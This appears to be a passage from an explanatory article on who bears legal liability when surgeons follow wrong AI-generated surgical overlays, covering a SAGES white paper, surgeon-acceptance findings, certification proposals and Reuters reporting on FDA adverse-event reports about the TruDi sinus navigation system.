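If a surgeon follows an AI system's wrong outline and injures a patient, there are few legal precedents for deciding who is responsible. In their white paper for SAGES, an American society of keyhole surgeons, Hashimoto and colleagues divide possible liability three ways. Developers may be liable for a defective design, poor testing or a failure to warn of known limits. Hospitals may be liable if they adopt an unsuitable system, neglect its updates or keep using it after its performance declines. Surgeons remain responsible for meeting the standard of care, meaning the care a reasonably competent colleague would have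 given. Contracts between developers and hospitals may shift some of the cost.

Courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors who blame a tool. A surgeon can be negligent for following advice that a prudent surgeon would have recognised as wrong. But surgeons in the gallbladder experiment accepted most of the wrong overlays. If most competent surgeons would have followed the same overlay, it is harder to call one of them careless and easier to argue that the developer should have foreseen the mistake. This argument is untested, and a court might respond that how surgeons judge still frames doesn't show how they would act during an operation.

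Rejecting the AI may not protect the surgeon either. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey of the public in which clinicians who rejected an AI's advice to depart from standard care were no safer from blame when the patient did badly. Some of the staff Lia and colleagues interviewed expected AI to help them in court, while others feared it would hurt them. A surgeon who follows an overlay mainly for legal protection is relying on it for a reason unrelated to its accuracy.

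Hashimoto and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit AI systems regularly and consider certifying surgeons to use particular ones. They want training to cover a system's known failures and when to override it. A certificate would mean more if surgeons had to reject a set share of wrong outlines in a simulator, rather than only attend a course.

In February 2026, Reuters examined reports to the FDA about TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the head. Before the manufacturer added AI in 2021, the agency had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury over about three years. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of those cases, the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong position for their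 instruments. Two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to an artery.

The company that now owns TruDi denies that there is credible evidence linking the system or its AI to the injuries. The reports are unconfirmed, and a device's use during an operation does not prove that it caused the harm. The later period was also longer, and the number of operations may have grown, so the rise in reports does not establish that the risk rose. To assess the device's role, investigators would need to know what the screen displayed before each injury, whether it was wrong, and whether the surgeon acted on it. Systems that automatically saved the display and the surgeon's response would let them answer those questions.
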